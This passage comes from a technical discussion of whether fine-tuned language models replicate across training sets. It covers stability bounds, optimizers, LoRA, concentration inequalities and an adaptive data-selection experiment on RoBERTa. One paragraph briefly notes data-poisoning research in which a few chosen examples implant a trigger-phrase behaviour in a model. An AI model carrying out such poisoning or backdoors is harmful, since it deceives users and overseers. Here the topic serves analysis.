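At a fixed number of epochs, T is proportional to n, and the bound on γ falls as n^{−1/(βs+1)}. More data improves the replicability bound only if the bound on γ falls faster than n^{−1/2}, which requires βs < 1. Even then, the replicability bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, with L = β = 1, s = 0.5 and three passes through 6,000 examples, one example per step, γ is at most 0.013, but the corresponding tolerance is 1.95 for a loss that never exceeds 1.

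Some common techniques lower these bounds. Weight decay of strength μ replaces β with β − μ, and once μ exceeds β, shared steps bring the runs closer together. Dropout reduces the effective L in the size of a step. Gradient clipping also limits the size of a step, but it doesn't reduce the other factor of L, which converts a distance between weights into a difference in loss.

The recursion predicts that an early difference has more steps in which to grow, and experiments agree. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) disturbed the weights of image classifiers and a BERT model during fine-tuning. Larger and earlier disturbances led to higher loss barriers between the resulting models. The experiments didn't replace training examples, so they don't measure c.

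### Momentum and Adam

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Unlike plain gradient descent, both move the weights along a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

Momentum alone has a manageable effect on stability on average. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved that for smooth convex losses, momentum increases the bound on the root-mean-square distance between neighbouring runs by a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^{3/2}, where m is the momentum parameter. This is about 32 for the usual m = 0.9. Their result averages over training sets, so it doesn't limit c. The effect can be far larger in the worst case. Lei and colleagues cite a smooth convex problem, constructed by Attia and Koren, on which γ grows exponentially with the number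 of steps when Nesterov's method, a form of momentum, is run with exact gradients.

Adam's division invalidates both parts of the convex proof. The length of a step no longer depends on L. In its first step, Adam moves every weight that has a noticeable gradient by almost exactly η, whatever the gradient's size. For a model with 110 million weights and η = 0.00002, the whole step can be 0.21 long. Plain gradient descent would need a gradient of length 10,500 to move as far. The learning rate in the table above is typical for Adam, which explains why plain gradient descent with that rate and L = 1 learns almost nothing.

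Shared steps can also move the runs apart, even on a convex loss. If the loss is w²/2 and two runs are at w = 0.000001 and w = −0.000001, plain gradient descent brings them closer together. Adam's first step instead moves each run about 0.00002, past zero to the other side, so the distance between them grows from 0.000002 to about 0.000038.

A stability proof for Adam must also track the running averages, which differ between the runs and affect later steps. In *On the Algorithmic Stability and Generalization of Adaptive Optimization Methods*, Nguyen, Reddi and colleagues (2022) use two linked recursions, one for the weights and one for the averages of squared gradients. They leave out momentum, use a decaying learning rate, and assume that the averages stay above a positive minimum. Their bound for Adam contains the factor exp((1 − β₂)D₂T), where β₂ controls how slowly the averages change,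 D₂ is a constant of at least 1.5, and T is the number of steps. At the usual value of β₂, 0.999, this factor is at least 2.3 after 563 steps and at least 4,600 after 5,625. If β₂ approaches 1 quickly enough during training, the exponential becomes a power of T.

### The first bounds for fine-tuning itself

None of these results uses the fact that training starts from a pre-trained model. Fu, So and Collier tried to use it in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023). Earlier measurements had shown that fine-tuned weights end up close to the pre-trained ones, so Fu et al. replaced the loss with its second-order (quadratic) approximation around w*, the weights at which fine-tuning would end.

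Their theorem for full fine-tuning assumes that the curvature of this quadratic lies between μ > 0 and β in every direction, that the loss at w* is zero for every example, and that training uses full gradient descent with η = 1/β. If w₀ denotes the pre-trained weights, removing one example moves the final weights, on average over training sets, by at most

√(2L‖w₀ − w*‖/β) / ( n[(1 − μ/β)^{−1/4} − 1] ).

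The bound falls as 1/n and is smaller when the pre-trained model is closer to w*. It also depends heavily on μ. With 6,000 examples, and with L, β and the distance to w* equal to 1, the bound is 0.09 for μ = 0.01 and 9.4 for μ = 0.0001.

The assumptions are hard to accept for a large network. Under the squared loss, the loss on a single example that the model fits exactly curves in only one direction per output, so μ is zero whenever the model has more weights than outputs. The assumptions would also mean that all training sets lead to the same model. If every example's loss is zero at w* and curves upwards in all directions, then w* is the unique minimum for each example, and the bound would measure only how far from w* training had stopped.

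For head tuning, Fu and colleagues assume that a linear boundary can separate the two classes of training examples. Without a regularizer, gradient descent then increases the weights without limit, but their direction converges to that of the widest-margin boundary. The bound on the change in direction after t steps has two parts. The first measures how far training is from convergence and is proportional to log log t / log t. The second measures how much removing an example can move the widest-margin boundary. In their main theorem, the second part is of order 1/√n and shrinks as the margin widens. In a corollary that uses the Lipschitz constant, it is of order 1/n.

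Neither version is enough for replicability. The order 1/√n is exactly the threshold at which more data stops helping. The convergence part doesn't depend on n, and it falls very slowly with more training, since log log t / log t is 0.28 after a thousand steps and 0.19 after a million. A small regularizer would give a provable rate of 1/n without assuming separable classes.

The head-tuning bound tightens with more steps, while the convex bound of Hardt and colleagues loosens. The two bounds describe different stages of training. Early on, each step can add to the influence of the differing example. Later, both runs approach their limits, which may be close together. The head-tuning theorem requires a low learning rate, but the rate doesn't appear in its bound, whereas the bound of Hardt and colleagues is proportional to it. Mosbach and colleagues had recommended low learning rates together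 with longer training, which fits the idea that training should get past the early stage.

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 11 language tasks, using ten random seeds for each. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 2.6 points. Three methods based on their theory lowered it to between 2.0 and 2.2 points. One of these methods trains 50 final layers at once and averages them. It had a larger effect in head tuning, where it lowered the average standard deviation over five tasks from 2.75 to 1.86 points.

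These experiments varied the seed but kept the training data fixed. Another experiment removed a random 10% of the training examples before each run. On five tasks the standard deviation averaged 2.75 points, against 2.72 on the same tasks when only the seed changed. Two such training sets share about 90% of their examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about independent samples. It also doesn't test whether the effect of a single example shrinks at the 1/n rate, although the spread fell on most tasks as the share of training data used rose from 40% to 100%.

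### Low-rank adapters

Later theoretical work studied LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pre-trained weights and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and rank r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 parameters instead of 589,824.

LoRA trains fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but the problem is still not convex, because LoRA multiplies two trained matrices. Suppose each matrix is a single number and the loss is (ab − 1)². The loss is zero at both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, but it is 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0. The two minima represent the same model, since ab = 1 at both. A bound on the distance between LoRA weights can therefore be large even when the models, and their risks, are identical.

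The available stability results concern average changes in loss. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) bounds the pointwise hypothesis stability of LoRA with dropout, which is the average change in a training example's loss when that example is removed. *FedLoDrop* (2025) extends the analysis to training spread over many devices and finds that more dropout lowers the bound, but acknowledges that non-convexity may leave gaps in the theory. Both build on the idea, formulated in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2022), that changing fewer weights acts as a hidden regularizer, keeping the model closer to its pre-trained weights. Because pointwise hypothesis stability measures only the removed example's loss, it doesn't limit the change in population risk.

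Other work on LoRA bounds the generalization gap without using stability. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the gap for LoRA with random factors is of order √(r/n), up to logarithmic factors, and *Beyond LoRA* (2026) compares variants using other bounds on the gap. As the previous section showed, a small gap does not imply replicable performance.

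A bound on excess risk limits how much two teams' models are likely to differ in risk when each team fine-tunes on newly drawn data. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) shows that the LoRA model with the lowest training loss has an expected excess risk of at most C·rd·log n/n, where r is the LoRA rank, d is the width of the matrix, n is the number of training examples and C is an unspecified constant. It also proves that no method can improve on the order rd/n in the worst case. If the expected excess risk is at most 0.00025, Markov's inequality implies that both teams' risks are within 0.01 of the lowest possible risk at least 95% of the time. With C = 1, r = 8 and d = 768, guaranteeing this through the bound takes about 490 million examples for one matrix. The bound assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss.

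### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

If fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the network's output is approximately linear in the change:

f_w(x) ≈ f_{w₀}(x) + ∇f_{w₀}(x)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f_{w₀}(x) then acts as a fixed feature vector, and the dot products of these vectors form the neural tangent kernel. Training becomes kernel regression, which is convex for the usual losses. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², the bound κ ≤ 2L²/λ applies again, but L now depends on the length of these gradients.

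In 2013, Ilja Kuzborskij and Francesco Orabona showed that, for linear least squares regularized towards a source model, learning is more stable when the source model suits the new task. One reason is that the squared length of the gradient of a non-negative β-smooth loss is at most 2β times the loss, a property that Lei and colleagues also use. With β = 1 and an average loss of 0.02, the root-mean-square gradient at the source model is at most 0.2. But a mislabelled replacement example can still have a large loss and gradient, so a good source model improves average stability more than it improves c.

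*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a fine-tuned network's outputs can be from those of its linear approximation when training includes a penalty for moving away from w₀. The bound assumes squared loss and gradient descent, and it increases with training time. The paper's objective sums the examples' losses instead of averaging them, so if λ stays fixed, the penalty weakens relative to the data as n grows. The regularized convex bound then becomes c ≤ 2L²/λ, which does not depend on n. The 1/n rate requires λ to grow in proportion to n.

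In their experiments, they trained LoRA on RoBERTa-base with AdamW and penalties of different strengths. On a film-review task, the results were:

| Penalty λ | Distance from pre-trained weights | Difference from linear model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

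A stronger penalty kept the weights closer to their starting point, with little loss of accuracy up to λ = 10. But weak penalties increased the difference from the linear model, and even the strongest one removed only about 40% of it. The remaining difference loosens the guarantee of replicability. If the linear models' risks are within ε of each other, and each real model's risk is within a of its linear counterpart's, then the real risks are guaranteed only to be within ε + 2a of each other. To guarantee that they differ by at most 0.01, a must be less than 0.005.

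The approximation doesn't hold for every task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour in fine-tuning with suitable prompts, but not in all cases. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) tests the approximation on a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B. A team can check the approximation for a given model and task by also training the linear version, but a check on one training set doesn't bound the worst case.

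### Limiting the information that data can pass on

A different approach limits the data's influence on the model to a few yes-or-no decisions. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) does this with BBoxER, a method that uses no gradients. An evolutionary algorithm proposes changes to the model, and the only information it receives from the training data is whether each changed model is better than the best one so far. With a fixed seed, k such comparisons can lead to at most 2ᵏ different final models, however many weights each change affects.

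Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of these models gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

Pr[ |generalization gap| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 · 2ᵏ · exp(−2nε²).

With 6,000 examples, a gap of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this allows 37 comparisons. With a gap of 0.01, it allows none. Labiad and colleagues used a few hundred model evaluations to improve the results of two language models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. They present the method as an addition to gradient-based training, not a replacement.

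Their bound on data poisoning is closer to replicability. If each of k comparisons is a majority vote of n examples, altering m of the examples changes the final model with probability at most k(2m + 1)/√(2πn). With one of 6,000 examples altered, this is at most 1.5% for one comparison and 57% for 37. The bound falls only as 1/√n. The worst case doesn't improve as n grows, because a single example can always decide a tied vote. So c can be as large as the difference in risk between two possible final models, and McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful guarantee.

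Two teams that share a seed can still obtain the same model if all their votes agree. If 55% of the examples in D favour one candidate, teams with 6,000 examples each will almost never disagree about it. If only 50.5% favour it, they will disagree 34% of the time. Close votes become more likely as the search continues, because the algorithm then compares candidates that are already similar. When accuracy decides the vote, the candidates in a close vote have nearly equal risk, so a disagreement has little effect on risk at first. But the teams' later proposals then differ, and none of these bounds limits how far apart the final risks can be.

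## When the conditions fail, and what weaker conditions still give

The replicability bound assumes that replacing any one training example has at most a small effect, that examples are drawn independently from a single source D, and that runs share a seed. Fine-tuning can break any of these assumptions. Some failures only increase the number of examples needed, while others leave no guarantee.

### One example that can tip a run

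Suppose that successful runs have an error rate of 20% and that collapsed runs, like the failed ones Mosbach and colleagues observed, have an error rate of 50%. If there is even one training set, however improbable, in which replacing a single example turns a success into a collapse, then c is about 0.3. At n = 6,000 and ρ = 0.05, the tolerance c√(n ln(2/ρ)) is then 45, which is uninformative because the risk cannot exceed 1.

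Recent data-poisoning research has found that a few deliberately chosen examples can implant a new behaviour in a model trained on far more ordinary data, so some examples have much more than 1/n of the influence. Often the behaviour appears only on inputs that contain a trigger phrase, in which case it affects γ more than c.

However, the two teams draw their examples at random, and dangerous training sets may be very rare under D. We would like to exclude these sets and loosen the bound only by their probability. But we cannot simply apply McDiarmid's inequality to the remaining training sets, because excluding some combinations usually makes the examples dependent. Suppose, for instance, that we keep only training sets with a positive majority. If 3,000 of the first 5,999 labels are positive, the last label must be positive.

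Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, gets around this by changing the function instead of the distribution. Let G be a collection of good training sets, and let p be the probability that a random training set is not in G. Suppose that any two good sets that differ in j examples have risks within jc of each other. For every training set S, good or bad, define

g(S) = inf over T in G of [ f(T) + c × (number of examples in which S and T differ) ].

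If S is good, g(S) = f(S), because T = S gives this value and no other good T gives a lower one. For a bad S, the value of f(S) plays no role. Replacing one example of S changes every bracketed value by at most c, so it changes g by at most c as well. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to g on all training sets. Since f and g can differ only on bad training sets, two teams that share a seed satisfy

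Pr[ |f(S) − f(S′)| > ε ] ≤ 2p + 2 exp( −ε² / (nc²) ).

Combes's own theorem is about a single training set and includes an extra shift of up to pnc, because f and g can have different means. The shift disappears here because g(S) − g(S′) has mean zero.

This resolves the biased coin example. If G is the set of all training sets with a positive majority, every training set in G leads to the same prediction, so c = 0 on G and the bound on ρ is 2p, which is below 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

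Rare collapses also weaken the guarantee only slightly. If p is 1%, the exponential term has to stay below 3% instead of 5%, and the largest scaled sensitivity κ that guarantees a one-point tolerance at n = 6,000 falls from 0.40 to 0.38. If a third of training sets lead to collapse, 2p is 67% and the bound is of little use, but no theorem could guarantee agreement in that case, because the teams really do disagree 44% of the time.

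It is hard to establish p and c for a real procedure. A team would need about 600 runs on fresh data without a collapse to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of collapse is below 0.5%. The team still could not tell from those runs how much replacing one training example can change the risk among successful runs.

Combes's condition also applies to pairs of good sets that can't be connected by single replacements without leaving G. Suppose the good sets form two families, with risks of 18% and 22%, separated by a thin band of bad sets. Single replacements within each family may barely change the risk, but two sets from different families can differ in only two examples and have risks four percentage points apart. Warnke's condition, in *On the method of typical bounded differences* (2012), limits only the effect of single replacements. Replacing one example may change the risk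 by at most c if the original training set is good, and by at most some larger d if it is bad.

In exchange, the failure term is much larger. We choose a factor s between 0 and 1, and the inequality then uses c + s(d − c) as the most each example can change the risk, except on an event with probability at most np/s. With n = 6,000, d = 0.3 and s = 0.0001, s(d − c) adds at most 0.00003 to c. But the failure term is below 1% only if p is below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

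Kutin and Niyogi assume weak error stability, which means that replacing one training example changes the risk by at most κ/n, except in a fraction δ of cases that falls exponentially with n. For large enough n and small enough t, the probability that the risk differs from its mean by t or more is then at most 4 exp(−nt²/(40κ²)). If we split the tolerance between two teams and set κ = 1, we need at least 8.1 million examples, compared with 36,889 under the original bound.

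| Result | Limit on the change in risk | Extra failure probability per training set | Exponent relative to McDiarmid's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combes | jc between any two good sets that differ in j examples | p | the same |
| Warnke | c for every replacement in a good set, d in a bad one | np/s | a quarter |
| Kutin and Niyogi | κ/n for all but a fraction δ of random replacements | none, but δ must be exponentially small | one eightieth |

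The repair weakens the bound less when a team can recognize the trouble in a single example, such as a garbled sentence pair. Excluding examples one at a time, by a fixed rule, leaves the others independent, and Warnke shows that the bound then has McDiarmid's full exponent again. The team can calculate c over the examples that pass the filter. A rule that compares examples with each other, or with a partly trained model, does not have this advantage.

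### Average sensitivity instead of the worst case

The Efron–Stein inequality, which the fair-coin example used in Steele's form, needs no limit on the largest change:

Var(f) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[ (f(S) − f(Sⁱ))² ],

where Sⁱ replaces the i-th example by a fresh draw from D. The proof starts from the same revisions Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁ as the proof of McDiarmid's inequality. The revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. The k-th revision is the difference between f(S) and its mean over the k-th example alone, averaged over all the later examples. Since averaging can only lower a mean square, the variance of the revision is at most the average variance of f when only the k-th example varies. And a variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws, which gives the k-th term of the sum.

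With a shared seed, Chebyshev's inequality again gives

ρ ≤ 2Var(f)/ε².

Suppose that replacing one of 6,000 examples changes the risk by 0.01 percentage points (0.0001) in root mean square. The variance of the risk is then at most ½ × 6,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00003, so its standard deviation is at most 0.55 percentage points. For a tolerance of one percentage point, ρ is at most 0.6. If the risks were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, ρ would be 0.20.

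If 0.0001 were a limit on every change, McDiarmid's inequality would give 0.38, so the average condition gives a weaker bound from the same number. To guarantee ρ = 5% with 6,000 examples, the root-mean-square change has to be below 0.000029, while c, the limit on every change, could be as large as 0.000067. But the root-mean-square change may be thousands of times smaller than the worst case. Rakhlin and colleagues point out that the root-mean-square change still has to fall faster than 1/√n for the variance to shrink with more data. They also give a version that removes an example instead of replacing it, which has no factor of ½ but doesn't need fresh examples.

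Very different kinds of behaviour can give the same root mean square. It is 0.01 points if every replacement changes the risk by 0.01 points, and also if one replacement in nine million changes it by 30 points and the rest do nothing. In the second case the risk takes only two values, 30 points apart, so the limit on the variance implies that two teams disagree with a probability of at most 0.07%. Chebyshev's inequality at a one-point tolerance gives a much weaker bound of 60%.

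Chebyshev's inequality is also inefficient for small ρ. Lowering ρ from 5% to 0.1% requires a root-mean-square change seven times smaller, while under McDiarmid's inequality c has to fall only by a factor of 1.4. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, obtain exponential bounds without a worst-case limit. They study the sum

V(S) = Σᵢ ( f(S) − f(S without example i) )²,

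which measures how sensitive the procedure is at one particular training set. The ordinary inequality uses only the mean of V. The exponential version bounds E[e^{s(f − E[f])}] through an exponential average of V, so large deviations of f are exponentially rare if V seldom rises far above its mean.

To control V, the paper uses the L_q stability coefficient

β_q = ( E | ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S without i), z) |^q )^{1/q}.

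For q = 1, β_q is hypothesis stability. For q = 2, it is a root mean square, and as q grows, it approaches the largest change that can occur with positive probability. The mean of V is at most nβ₂², and its higher moments depend on β_q for larger q. An exponential bound requires that nβ_{4q}² grow no faster than roughly in proportion to q.

In the most favourable case, V is the same for every training set and no single example dominates it. Applying the inequality to f(S) − f(S′) then gives a tolerance of 2√(2E[V] ln(2/ρ)). If removing an example changes the risk by a root mean square of 0.0001, the tolerance at ρ = 5% is 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 from Chebyshev's inequality. At ρ = 0.1%, it is 6 points, compared with 35 from Chebyshev's.

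Occasional collapses remove this advantage. If one removal in nine million changes every test loss by 0.3 and the rest change nothing, β₂ is 0.0001 but β₁₆ is 0.11, about a thousand times larger. The exponential version therefore suits procedures whose sensitivity varies moderately between training sets. For a procedure that is stable except for very rare collapses, it makes more sense to account separately for the training sets that cause them, as Combes does.

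### Examples that come in groups

Fine-tuning datasets often contain near-duplicates, several questions about one document, or many labels from one annotator, so the examples are not independent. If the groups of related examples are independent of each other, we can treat each group as a single input to McDiarmid's inequality. Warnke groups inputs the same way for random graphs, where one input contains all the possible edges from one vertex to later vertices.

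Let n examples form n/k groups of size k. Replacing a whole group takes k single replacements, so it changes the risk by at most kc. The sum of squares becomes (n/k)(kc)² = knc², and the required sample size is

n ≥ kκ² ln(2/ρ)/ε².

Groups of ten therefore raise the requirement for κ = 1 from 36,889 examples to about 369,000. For a fixed n, the tolerance grows by a factor of √k, so a team with 6,000 examples and κ = 0.40 can guarantee a tolerance of 3.2 points instead of 1.

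When groups have unequal sizes k₁, k₂ and so on, the factor k becomes Σkⱼ²/n, and one large group can account for most of it. If one annotator contributes 1,000 of the 6,000 examples and the other 5,000 are independent, the factor is about 168. Warnke's inequality can also be applied to groups of random size. We set a limit on group size, calculate the bound for groups within it, add the probability that some group exceeds it, and allow for a small shift in the mean.

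The factor k is exact for duplicates. If every example appears k times, the fraction of positive labels has k times the variance it would have with n independent examples. The variance increases less when examples in a group are only loosely related. If any two labels from the same group have a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r, which is 1.9 for groups of ten with r = 0.1. McDiarmid's inequality cannot take this correlation into account because it depends only on the largest possible change.

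Examples written by a language model are an extreme case. If we treat the choice of generating model as random, all n examples form one group, so k equals n and the tolerance is no better than the trivial limit of about κ. If both teams use the same generator and produce each example in a separate, independent request, we can take D to be that generator's output distribution. The examples are then independent and the original bound applies, but it doesn't cover data from another generator. Similarly, two teams that hire the same annotators may get closer results than teams with entirely fresh data would.

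### Losses without an upper limit

Many training losses, unlike the error rate, have no maximum. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million has a logistic loss of 13.8 on that example. c can still be finite when the loss is unbounded, as it was for the regularized layer on a frozen network, where no example's gradient could be longer than L. Under the squared loss, however, an extreme label has an extreme gradient. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári note that ridge regression, which combines the squared loss with a penalty on large weights, is not uniformly stable when the labels are unbounded.

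For this case, they prove an exponential bound on the difference between the risk and its leave-one-out estimate. The bound still requires the moments of the label's fourth power to grow slowly, which rules out even normally distributed labels.

Other results require only a few finite moments. Mollenhauer and Fiedler (2025), in *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces*, prove a version of McDiarmid's inequality with explicit constants. Let one example vary while the others stay fixed at their worst values. Let s be the standard deviation of the risk, and let h be the fourth root of its mean fourth power around the mean. Applied to the difference between two teams' risks, their result gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

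|f(S) − f(S′)| ≤ s√(4n ln(2/ρ)) + 2.66 h (4n/ρ)^{1/4}.

The first term behaves like McDiarmid's bound, and the second accounts for rare, extreme examples. For the fraction of heads in fair coin flips, s and h are both 1/(2n). With n = 6,000 and ρ = 0.05, the two terms are 2.5 and 0.6 points. The tolerance is therefore 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 from McDiarmid's inequality. If h is ten times as large and s stays the same, the tolerance rises to 8.3 points.

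*Stability beyond bounded differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound with a similar pair of terms but much larger constants. With four finite moments and a root-mean-square change of 1/n, the exponential term alone requires more than 70 million examples for ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, while the Efron–Stein and Chebyshev inequalities together require 200,000. Its results also cover cases with infinite variance, where the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size. A power-law term is unavoidable with heavy tails, because a single extreme example can cause most of a large deviation.

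If the risk has a limit on one side, that side can have an exponential bound even when the variance is infinite, as Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026) show in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*. A non-negative loss cannot bring the risk below zero, so their theorem applies to unusually good models. For some power a between 1 and 2, it requires a finite limit W on the sum, over examples, of the average a-th power of the distance between the risk and the lowest value that changing that one example could produce. Then

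Pr[ f ≤ E[f] − t ] ≤ exp( −((a − 1)/a) (tᵃ/W)^{1/(a−1)} ).

Replicability requires bounds on both sides, so this does not limit ρ. It does imply that when two teams' risks are very far apart, it is probably because one model came out unusually bad.

All three moment-based results allow extreme values of the example being replaced but still take the worst case over the other n − 1 examples. They therefore don't help with the biased coin, where an ordinary label can determine the prediction.

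### Separate seeds

For two teams with separate seeds, the earlier bound treated the seed as a single further input. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, divide it into T independent parts, such as the random choices made at different steps. Let b be the most that changing one part can change the risk. Let c̄ be the most that replacing one example can change the risk averaged over seeds. If we first reveal the examples and then the parts of the seed, the argument behind McDiarmid's inequality gives

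Pr[ |f(S, r) − f(S′, r′)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp( −ε² / (nc̄² + Tb²) ).

Using c̄ instead of c can help a great deal. Suppose collapse raises the risk by 0.3, and replacing one example raises the probability of collapse from 10% to 10.1%. The risk then jumps by 0.3 for some seeds, but the average over seeds changes by only 0.0003.

The condition on b is harder to meet. In a run of 563 steps with a separate dropout mask at each step, b has to be below 0.00022 for ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, even if the examples have no influence. If one early mask can make a run collapse, b is 0.3. Elisseeff and colleagues apply their theory to bagging, which trains T models on random subsets of the data and averages their predictions. Each subset then affects only 1/T of the average, so Tb² is at most 1/T for an absolute-error loss with predictions and losses between 0 and 1. They conclude that T of order √n is enough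 for their generalization bounds to converge. For n = 6,000, √n is about 77, and with 77 models the seed part alone still allows a difference of 22 points between two teams. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point would take about 37,000 models.

A team can also drop b and bound only the average over seeds. The probability that two teams' seed-averaged risks differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−ε²/(nc̄²)). This bound covers the training procedure but not the single model that each team keeps. If 10% of runs collapse on every training set, the seed-averaged risks can be identical while two individual runs disagree 18% of the time. *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L₂-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the same limitation in generalization bounds. Bounds based on seed-averaged stability hold only on average over the algorithm's randomness, while the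 best joint bounds require uniform stability for most seeds.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the generalization gap under an intermediate stability condition. When neighbouring training sets are used with the same seed, the change in loss must be small in mean square over seeds, but not for every seed. For most training sets, the root mean square of the gap over seeds is then small. Occasional seeds can still give a large gap, and their frequency is limited only through an inequality like Chebyshev's.

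For replicability, the Efron–Stein inequality can include the seed in a similar way. With the seed as input number n + 1, it becomes

Var(f) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[ (f(S, r) − f(Sⁱ, r))² ] + Eₛ[ Varᵣ(f) ].

The last term is the seed term from the two-part variance formula. Jordan estimated a seed standard deviation of 0.21 points for BERT. Including this seed variation in the earlier calculation with a root-mean-square change of 0.0001 raises the bound on ρ from 0.60 to 0.69.

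### A second sample from a different source

The second team may collect its sentence pairs a year later, from other websites or with new labelling instructions. Its examples then come from a distribution D′ instead of D. Suppose that we still measure both models' risks on D. The two mean risks can now differ by some amount Δ, and McDiarmid's inequality shows only that f(S) − f(S′) is close to Δ. If Δ is larger than the tolerance, more data makes failure more certain:

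Pr[ |f(S) − f(S′)| ≤ ε ] ≤ exp( −(Δ − ε)² / (nc²) ).

For κ = 1 and a tolerance of one point, 36,889 examples guarantee replication at least 95% of the time when the sources are the same. If the means differ by two points, the same number of examples guarantees that replication fails at least 97.5% of the time.

Stability does limit how large Δ can be. Let v be the total variation distance between D and D′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. We can draw examples from the two distributions in pairs so that the members of each pair differ with probability v. Two training sets drawn this way differ in nv examples on average, and each of these changes the risk by at most c, so

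|Δ| ≤ nvc = κv.

If new instructions change 2% of the labels, Δ is at most 2 points for κ = 1 and 0.8 points for κ = 0.40. This limit doesn't shrink as n grows with κ fixed, because the number of changed examples rises as fast as the influence of each one falls. With κ = 0.40 and 6,000 examples per team, the guaranteed tolerance at ρ = 0.05 rises from 1 point to 1.8 points. If each team also tests its model on its own source, the error rates can differ by up to v more, because even a single fixed model's error rates on D and D′ can differ by v.

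## Adaptive data selection: a replicability bound and its test

The bounds so far are for training that gives every example the same weight. Many fine-tuning methods instead select data adaptively, using a rule that gives some examples more weight than others, often based on how well the current model handles them. Replacing one example can therefore change the weights of all the others. Singh and Sorrell, whose definition of performance replicability opened this discussion, studied this case in their August 2025 paper. They applied McDiarmid's inequality to fine-tuning with adaptive weights, then fine-tuned a language model under six weighting rules to see how often its accuracy replicated.

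### Six rules and a measure of their sensitivity

A selection rule Q gives the example at position i a weight qᵢ, and the n weights add up to 1. Training then lowers the weighted average loss Σᵢ qᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ). Singh and Sorrell compare these rules:

- Uniform weights of 1/n, which is ordinary fine-tuning.
- Importance weighting, which favours genres of text that are more common in the target data than in the source data. A smoothing constant λ keeps the ratio from becoming extreme.
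- Confidence sampling, with weights proportional to (1 − p)^{1/τ}, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The lower the temperature τ, the more the weight concentrates on examples that the model gets wrong.
- Curriculum learning, which begins with the examples that have the lowest loss under the initial model and gradually adds harder ones. All active examples have equal weight.
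- An uncertainty-aware curriculum, which multiplies a weight for low confidence by a weight for low loss.
- Gradient-based selection, with weights proportional to exp(‖∇ℓ‖/τ), which favours the examples that would change the model most.

Selection sensitivity is the furthest that the weights can move when we replace one training example:

Δ_Q = sup ½ Σᵢ | qᵢ − qᵢ′ |,

where qᵢ and qᵢ′ are the weights at position i before and after the replacement. The expression after the supremum is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights, or the share of the total weight that moves from some positions to others.

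Their main lemma states that replacing one example changes the population risk by at most

c ≤ CΔ_Q/n, with C = MηEG.

Here M is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, η the learning rate, E the number of epochs, and G the greatest length of any example's gradient. (Singh and Sorrell write c for the constant C.) The scaled sensitivity κ is therefore CΔ_Q, and McDiarmid's inequality with a split tolerance gives their theorem:

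ρ ≤ 4 exp( −ε²n / (2C²Δ_Q²) ).

Applying the inequality directly to the difference in risk would again give a sharper bound. The number of examples needed for a given ρ increases quadratically with selection sensitivity, so a rule with twice the sensitivity needs four times the data. The abstract mistakenly attributes this quadratic increase to the failure probability.

### The experiment

Singh and Sorrell used MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs from several genres. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 6,000 pairs from the target genres for three epochs, using AdamW and batches of 32. They either started from the pre-trained model (direct fine-tuning) or first tuned it on 15,000 pairs from other genres with uniform weights (two-stage fine-tuning). They ran each configuration with ten seeds,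 compared the accuracies of every pair of runs, and counted a difference of more than one percentage point as a failure.

| Rule | Listed Δ_Q | Accuracy, direct (%) | Failures, direct | Accuracy, two-stage (%) | Failures, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 73.11 ± 0.23 | 14.44% | 82.16 ± 0.21 | 2.22% |
| Importance weighting | 0.625 | 75.23 ± 0.64 | 33.33% | 82.35 ± 0.33 | 6.67% |
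| Confidence sampling | 5.00 | 76.44 ± 0.97 | 34.74% | 82.29 ± 0.53 | 13.33% |
| Curriculum | 6.67 | 73.69 ± 1.46 | 62.22% | 84.78 ± 0.95 | 37.78% |
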